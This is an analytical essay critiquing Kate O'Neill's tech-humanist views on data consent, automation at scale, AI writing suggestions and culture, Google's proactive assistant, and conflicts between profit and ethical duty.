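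### Advice to individuals and support for regulation

People have the best chance to control a photo before they upload it. Suppose a woman uploads a selfie for a caricature, reads a warning the next day and switches off training in her settings. OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations. She can delete the old one, and OpenAI says it will remove the data within 30 days, unless it has already removed her identity from it and separated it from her account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. If she later clicks "thumbs up" on a new caricature, OpenAI may train on that whole conversation despite her opt-out.

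O'Neill's advice to individuals mostly concerns the point when data is collected. She tells people to pause when a game encourages them and many others to share specific information. She recommends turning off automatic face tagging on Facebook and switching off smart speakers when they aren't in use. She checks her settings and old posts on one platform each week, and also does a quarterly review and an annual audit. She has not taken a commercial DNA test, because "bad outcomes always seemed possible", and she advises readers to pay for fried chicken with cash rather than by facial recognition.

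This is sensible but takes a lot of work, and few people will audit themselves every year. O'Neill seems to know that. She compares careful sharing to recycling a bottle, which is worth doing even though industry has to make most of the cuts in emissions. She also told NPR that new regulation was needed to hold companies accountable for how they use data.

In January 2019 O'Neill called the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the most comprehensive set of rules protecting individuals' data. She noted approvingly that American companies had to obey it. Google had just been fined €50 million under the law for unclear disclosures. According to a summary by HCCA, a healthcare compliance association, the GDPR also generally forbids further uses of data that are incompatible with the original purpose, unless the person consents or a law permits the use for an important public interest. This is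 close to O'Neill's own condition for secondary use. She was less hopeful about the US, where she thought many people would struggle to imagine which body would enforce such rules.

### Data as money

In the same post, O'Neill suggested that people think of their data as money so that they would take care not to spend it foolishly. She used the comparison "just this once". She is "not a fan of the idea of data as currency", partly because human experience has more dimensions than a monetary metaphor conveys.

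O'Neill's case rests on the idea that customers entrust their information to companies, and accepting something in trust creates a continuing duty. This gives her another reason, which she does not state, to be reluctant to treat data as money. When I pay a baker for bread, he may spend the money however he likes and owes me nothing more. If data were money, a company that gave a customer a discount in exchange for her records would likewise owe her nothing more.

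The comparison to money also misleads people about the risk. Someone who spends $20 knows what she has lost, but if she posts a photo, she may feel she has lost nothing because she still has it. Strangers can then copy the photo as often as they like, for purposes nobody has thought of yet.

### The limits of consent

Meg Leta Jones, a professor of technology at Georgetown University, told Dazed that consent must be "specific, informed, freely given, and revocable", and that technology companies usually fail on at least a couple of these. Consent is very hard to make specific when future uses are unknown. Flickr opened in 2004, researchers published in 2014 the list of photos that IBM later drew on, and IBM released its dataset in 2019. In 2013 nobody could have told West what she would be agreeing to. She would have signed a form covering "any future research" without learning much about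 what it allowed.

Organisations often find new uses for data after collecting it. O'Neill partly misses this when she writes that the organisations collecting photos "know exactly what they're building". If they did, they could tell people when collecting the photos. When a use comes later, the company has to ask again or find some other check. OECD guidance suggests that an ethics board might decide case by case when a new use was not foreseen and asking everyone again is impractical. However, a company that appoints its own board may get the answer it wants.

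Consent also works badly when one person's data reveals something about another. A man's DNA test, for example, reveals something about his sister. ChatGPT users who connect their phone's address book give OpenAI contact details of people who have never used the service. O'Neill recognises that people's data is connected in this way. In the talk *Tech Humanism*, she describes smart thermostats that send their settings to a central server, where an algorithm combines them and may then change the temperature in somebody else's home.

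Her insurance example shows that volunteers' informed consent doesn't protect everyone affected by their data. Suppose an insurer trains an ageing model on photos from a million volunteers who understand and accept the purpose, then uses it to set prices for 20 million customers. At least 19 million of those customers never gave a photo for training, and some will pay more because of the volunteers' photos. One volunteer's refusal would have made little difference, since the model would have learned almost the same thing from the other 999,999.

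For reasons like these, Ignacio Cofone, a professor of AI law, argues in *Is Our Privacy Law Ready for the Age of AI?*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, that consent-based laws are poorly suited to an economy built on AI. He would regulate how companies use data more than how they collect it. For example, a law could forbid insurers from setting prices based on how old a person's face looks, regardless of who supplied the training photos. This approach fits O'Neill's principle that what data can do matters most, and it would protect the 19 million better than her advice to think before posting.

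Rules about use are not enough either, because data can pass to someone who ignores them. After the Taliban took power in Afghanistan in 2021, O'Neill wrote about reports that the US aid agency USAID had asked its partners to remove photos and other information that could put people in danger. The photos may have been harmless when they were posted. Rules about their use would not have restrained the Taliban, so it would have been safest not to take or keep them. Martin Tisné therefore seems right to say in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A* that individual privacy is necessary but not sufficient for regulating AI.

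Suppose a cosmetics chain runs a contest for then-and-now photos, promising to display the winners in its shops. Six months later, its data team wants to use all the entries to train software that guesses customers' ages and recommends creams. Under O'Neill's conditions, the chain should ask the entrants again, leave out anyone who doesn't reply and check whether other people appear in the photos. It should also have deleted the losing entries when the contest ended, unless the entrants had agreed to let it keep them. Even if every entrant agrees to the new use, the chain still has to consider the customers whose ages the software will guess, most of whom never entered the contest.

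## Personalizing and automating decisions for large numbers of people

The cosmetics chain's customers will never see the data used to train the system that guesses their ages, only the creams it recommends. O'Neill's claims about scale are mostly about people who, like these customers, see a system's results but not the data behind them. In the slides, O'Neill writes that data and algorithms increasingly determine human experience. "Determine" is accurate for a bank's program that refuses a loan, but too strong for a streaming service that reorders its films, since the order only influences what a viewer picks.

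### "Experience at scale is culture"

O'Neill's main example is Amazon Go, a chain of grocery shops without tills. Cameras and sensors tracked what each customer took off the shelf, and the system charged it to that customer's phone. Because the system billed whoever picked up an item, the app told new customers not to take anything off the shelf for anyone else. O'Neill asks audiences around the world whether they have ever got something down from a shelf for another shopper, and she says nearly everyone has. In the talk *Tech Humanism*, she predicted that Amazon Go would become "the dominant model of retail". She wondered how long it would be before people stopped helping each other in shops, and then altogether.

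The prediction about retail was wrong. Axios' *Amazon closing Fresh and Go stores as it expands Whole Foods* (2026) reported the end of the chain in January 2026, and Amazon said the stores lacked "the right economic model needed for large-scale expansion". Other companies still use the checkout technology at more than 360 sites, including a hospital cafeteria and a sports arena. O'Neill offered no evidence that Go's customers became less helpful elsewhere.

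The example is still useful because it complicates her line that "machines are what we encode of ourselves". In the talk she explains that people encode their biases and values, and she urges them to encode their "best selves". But presumably nobody at Amazon objected to helping short people reach the baby food, and the rule followed from how the system assigned purchases. A machine can spread behaviour that none of its makers wanted. A team that examines only its own values will miss this, and would do better to watch people shop.

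In the slides, O'Neill first writes that experience at scale "changes" culture, then replaces "changes" with "is". The second version is catchier but less informative. If culture just means whatever large numbers of people experience, every popular product is culture and no evidence could count against the claim. The first version is the one worth testing, because it could be false.

O'Neill rewrites a remark by Bill Gates that automation magnifies the efficiency or inefficiency of a business operation. Her version, about the fairness or injustice of a whole society, is harder to use because a manager can inspect and repair an operation before automating it, but can't repair a society before a product launch. Her version also isn't always true. The hospital algorithm's racial gap shrank when its maker gave it a better target than cost, even though the society was still unequal. Gates's narrower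 wording works better for fairness too, because a company that automates a biased process will repeat the bias.

### Guidelines for automation

O'Neill's practical advice to companies, given in *Kate O'Neill on bringing a human-centered approach to product management* (Suzuno, 2020), starts with stating their purpose in three to five words. Her model is Disney's theme parks, whose purpose she gives as "create magical experiences", and she considers their billion-dollar investment in electronic wristbands a perfect expression of it. Such a statement helps a company turn down projects unrelated to its business. But it does little to limit how the company treats people, since tracking a family's every step around the park could also be justified as creating magical experiences.

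The next four guidelines come from O'Neill's conference talk to product managers, summarised in Mind the Product's *Designing Meaningful Human Experiences by Kate O'Neill* (2019). She told them to automate the meaningful as well as the menial. This is consistent with her warning that humans can't leave meaning up to machines, because people can decide which distinctions matter before software applies them. When O'Neill worked at Netflix, its database gave each film a single genre, so a romantic comedy had to be listed as either a comedy or a romance. She and the database team changed the structure to allow several genres per film, and she says Netflix's later recommendation software, which served millions of viewers, depended on that flexibility.

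She also told the product managers to "automate empathy". Although she stresses that machines have no lived experience, the phrase makes sense if the empathy belongs to the person who writes the rule. A considerate employee might decide to stop sending nursery advertisements to anyone who closes a baby registry, and software can apply that rule to every customer without feeling anything.

The guideline to use human data respectfully applies most directly to personalization. In *Aligning Business Objectives and Human Outcomes in Digital Transformation*, an interview for the professional association ISACA, O'Neill says that relevance is a form of respect and so is discretion, because "we don't want to freak anyone out by over-personalizing". The two can conflict. Suppose a pharmacy knows that a customer has bought a pregnancy test. Vitamin coupons might be relevant, but the pharmacy doesn't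 know the result or who else opens her post. O'Neill doesn't say which should take priority. Discretion seems the better choice when a guess is this sensitive, since the customer can find the vitamins herself but can't undo the disclosure.

O'Neill then asks companies to reinvest what they gain from automation in "humanity and human experiences". She does not say how much they should reinvest or who should benefit, so a company could meet her request by retraining its clerks or redecorating its shops. People harmed by the automation have the strongest claim on the money, which could pay for staff to hear their appeals.

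Finally, a team should ask what will happen if the product succeeds "beyond our wildest dreams". This may be the most useful of these questions, because a small trial can miss effects that matter only when millions of people change their behaviour. O'Neill applied the question to Netflix, whose features make it easy to keep watching, and asked Suzuno whether bingeing is "the behavior we want to make successful".

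### Harms of action and harms of inaction

In *An Excerpt from What Matters Next*, O'Neill writes that evolution has left people inclined to play it safe even when a rational assessment favours an opportunity. Her paired test counters this tendency by making the downsides of refusing a technology visible.

As with IBM's faces, the test has no rule for weighing the two kinds of harm against each other or for deciding whose harms count. In *Google AI World Model*, a May 2025 essay from KO Insights, O'Neill counts lost privacy, which harms users, among the harms of action, and "falling behind competitors", which harms the company, among the harms of inaction. If both go into the same calculation, a company can nearly always find a harm of inaction large enough to justify going ahead. It would be safer to list harms to the company separately.

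An invented example shows how much the test can help a manager. An energy company decides each year which of its 5 million customers qualify for a low-income discount. Software gets 2% of the decisions wrong, which is 100,000 people. Half of those errors affect the 500,000 customers who have moved recently and have short payment records, so their error rate is 10%, against about 1.1% for everyone else. The company's staff, who phone customers and ask, get 4% of the decisions wrong, with the same error rate in both groups. The last column of the table shows a third arrangement, in which staff handle the recent movers and software handles the rest.

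| Wrong decisions | Staff only | Software only | Staff for recent movers, software for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among 500,000 recent movers | 20,000 (4%) | 50,000 (10%) | 20,000 (4%) |
| Among 4.5 million others | 180,000 (4%) | 50,000 (1.1%) | 50,000 (1.1%) |
| Total | 200,000 | 100,000 | 70,000 |

Replacing the company's staff with the software would cause 30,000 more errors for recent movers and 130,000 fewer for everyone else. A manager who asks O'Neill's questions would find both numbers, which the overall rate of 2% hides. Her questions don't settle whether preventing 130,000 errors justifies causing the other 30,000. Her stated goal of "the best futures for the most people" seems to favour the software, because it improves the odds for 4.5 million customers, but her concern for whoever bears the most risk favours keeping the staff.

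The mixed arrangement is better than software alone for recent movers and better than staff alone for everybody else, and it makes neither group worse off. A manager who only compares adopting the software with rejecting it could easily overlook this option. It costs more than software alone because staff still make a tenth of the decisions, so reinvesting the gains here means using some of them to pay for that work. Recent movers would still face more than three times the error rate of other customers.

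Error rates also don't show whether the same customers are misjudged repeatedly. If the staff's mistakes are random, the chance that they get the same customer wrong two years in a row is 0.16%, or about 1 in 600. If the software makes mistakes when a customer's payment record is short, a customer who moves every year may get the same wrong answer every year. Such repeated errors are a better reason to worry about automation than the total number of errors, which is lower for the software in this example.

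### Whether AI writing suggestions change culture

Writing software tests O'Neill's claim about culture better than a defunct chain of shops does, because the same few AI models now suggest words to people in many countries. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in one country all their lives. Each participant wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Sixty-five participants, chosen at random, saw autocomplete suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other 53 wrote without help.

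The AI's suggestions made Indian and American writing more alike. The average similarity between their essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (the maximum is 1). A program trained to guess the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time for essays written without AI and 83.5% for essays written with it. For the leave emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, so the change went beyond which foods and festivals people named. The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Indians who wrote about Diwali with its help tended to mention lights, sweets and family gatherings and to leave out the worship.

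AI shifted Indians' writing toward Americans' unaided style more than it shifted Americans' writing toward Indians' unaided style, but both effects were small. The significance test for the similarity scores also makes these effects look more certain than they are, because it treats nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as separate observations when only 118 people wrote the essays. People's choices barely changed either, with 3 of the 24 Indians who wrote alone naming Christmas as their favourite festival, compared with 5 of the 36 who had AI suggestions.

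A newer experiment found that AI drafts can make people's emails either more direct or less direct. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, asked 86 Japanese and 89 American workers to write three emails to a boss in their own language. They wrote the first alone. For each of the other two, they could edit an AI draft, which was direct in one case and indirect and apologetic in the other. The researchers counted signs of politeness and indirectness per 100 words. Compared with the emails people wrote alone, the Japanese emails had 3.7 fewer with the direct draft, and the American emails had 4.9 more with the apologetic draft. Drafts that matched the writer's culture changed the count by about 0.5 or less.

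This is less surprising than it sounds, because participants' final emails were, on average, more than 85% AI text, so a draft further from someone's usual style was bound to move the email further from it too. The researchers had also picked the drafts for maximum contrast and analysed only people who opened both, which excluded more than a third of the Americans. But the result supports O'Neill's claim about encoding, because whoever sets the style of the draft largely sets the style of the email.

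Both experiments lasted one session, so neither can show that people write differently after they stop using the AI. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for changes in published news. Juzek gave an OpenAI model the first halves of news sentences and compared its endings with the real ones to find the words it overuses. In English, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 of 100,000 endings, while the journalists used it in 16. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, each language's 20 most overused words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages, with an average increase of 15.1% across all 34. Comparison words became 4.5% less common. This change is at the scale O'Neill has in mind, but the study can't separate journalists publishing text that AI wrote from journalists changing how they themselves write. The latter would be much stronger evidence that the technology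 changes culture.

### Google's "world model" and human agency

O'Neill's KO Insights essay on Google is about software that makes choices for people as well as suggesting words. In May 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the company was extending Gemini, its AI model, into a "world model" that could make plans by simulating aspects of the world. Google wanted it to power an assistant that acts before the user asks. O'Neill imagines a phone that, by 6:47 in the morning, has read its owner's emails, checked the calendar against biometric data and the weather, and decided the owner should take an umbrella and a new route to work. She worries that people who let an assistant act for them go "from agent to passenger". She adds that Google has to satisfy advertisers as well as users.

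The worry is reasonable, but it applies much more to some features than to others. A user can ignore the assistant's advice about an umbrella, but if the assistant books a restaurant, the user may never see the alternatives or find out whether an advertiser paid for the choice. O'Neill overstates the problem when she writes that predictive AI "eliminates unexpected discoveries by design", because a designer can also make a recommendation system include unfamiliar things, as her own view of encoding implies.

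O'Neill also misreads her main source, a VentureBeat (2025) report. She says the morning scene "isn't speculative", but the report mentions search history, Gmail and calendars, not biometric data. She describes Google's assistant as one that "thinks things into existence" and asks whose thoughts those would be. In the report, a Google executive used the phrase for what Gemini would let users do. O'Neill applies it to the machine instead, which matters because her argument is about whether the user or the machine is in charge.

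Her contrast between Google and Microsoft is no better supported. She writes that Google wants to guide users toward predetermined outcomes, while Microsoft's "UI for AI" keeps human agency as "the prime mover". "UI for AI", or user interface for AI, was Microsoft's slogan for Copilot, the assistant in its office software. According to VentureBeat, Microsoft used the same conference to promote tools for building agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and its chief executive had also discussed world models. VentureBeat did contrast the two companies, but on commercial grounds. It said Microsoft had practical products that businesses could use right away, while Google was making a longer-term bet. Comparing particular features, such as which actions need the user's approval and which the user can undo, would be a better way to judge which company leaves people more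 in control.

### When profit and duty conflict

Google's divided loyalty to users and advertisers is a problem for O'Neill's wider approach, because she often writes as if design can remove such conflicts. In a podcast interview on Podbean, she said that discussions of ethics and governance "all tend to come down to" alignment between what a business and the person on the other side are trying to do. She told ISACA that this alignment "tends to make the relationship more profitable", which allows for exceptions.

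Even on O'Neill's own account, ethics requires more than alignment between a company and its customers. A viewer who wants another episode at one in the morning and a streaming service that wants to keep a subscriber are aligned. O'Neill still asks whether bingeing is good for people, so she must be using some further standard. Alignment with customers also leaves out people who aren't customers. If a landlord buys software to screen tenants, the landlord and the software company may both be satisfied even though it wrongly rejects a family who has no part in their relationship.

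O'Neill told Suzuno that if a product changes behaviour in a way that is bad for customers, the company should take "a slightly different approach" and can still succeed. Suppose that playing the next episode automatically earns a streaming service an extra $10 million a year, and a version that pauses after two episodes earns an extra $7 million. Following O'Neill's advice would cost the service $3 million a year, which many companies could accept. But if every version that treats customers decently loses money, the duties that she bases on trust and respect still apply, and the company would have to drop the feature. O'Neill doesn't put it so bluntly, and Suzuno concedes in the article that a business may launch the feature anyway.

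O'Neill's best reply is that companies create many of these conflicts themselves through the goals they set. In Electric Ladies Podcast's *What's a 'Tech Humanist'?* (2025), she says technology should strengthen the alignment between business and human outcomes instead of amplifying "only the business objective side". The page for *Tech Humanist* on KO Insights calls for goals well beyond profit and loss. A streaming service that rewards managers for hours watched will resist any pause between episodes. But if subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, the extra hours bring in no money directly, and a service that rewarded managers for keeping subscribers might lose very little money by adding the pause.

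This reply works when the company has chosen a bad target, but not when the harm itself is profitable, as with a lender that makes most of its profit from late fees. That lender would have to give up income while its rivals kept theirs, and O'Neill expects some companies to go on "pushing the envelope on what they can get away with". Her slides also call for "sensible regulations" from governments, which matter more for this lender than anything she says about alignment. A legal cap on late fees would apply to its rivals too, so the lender could treat borrowers decently without losing ground.
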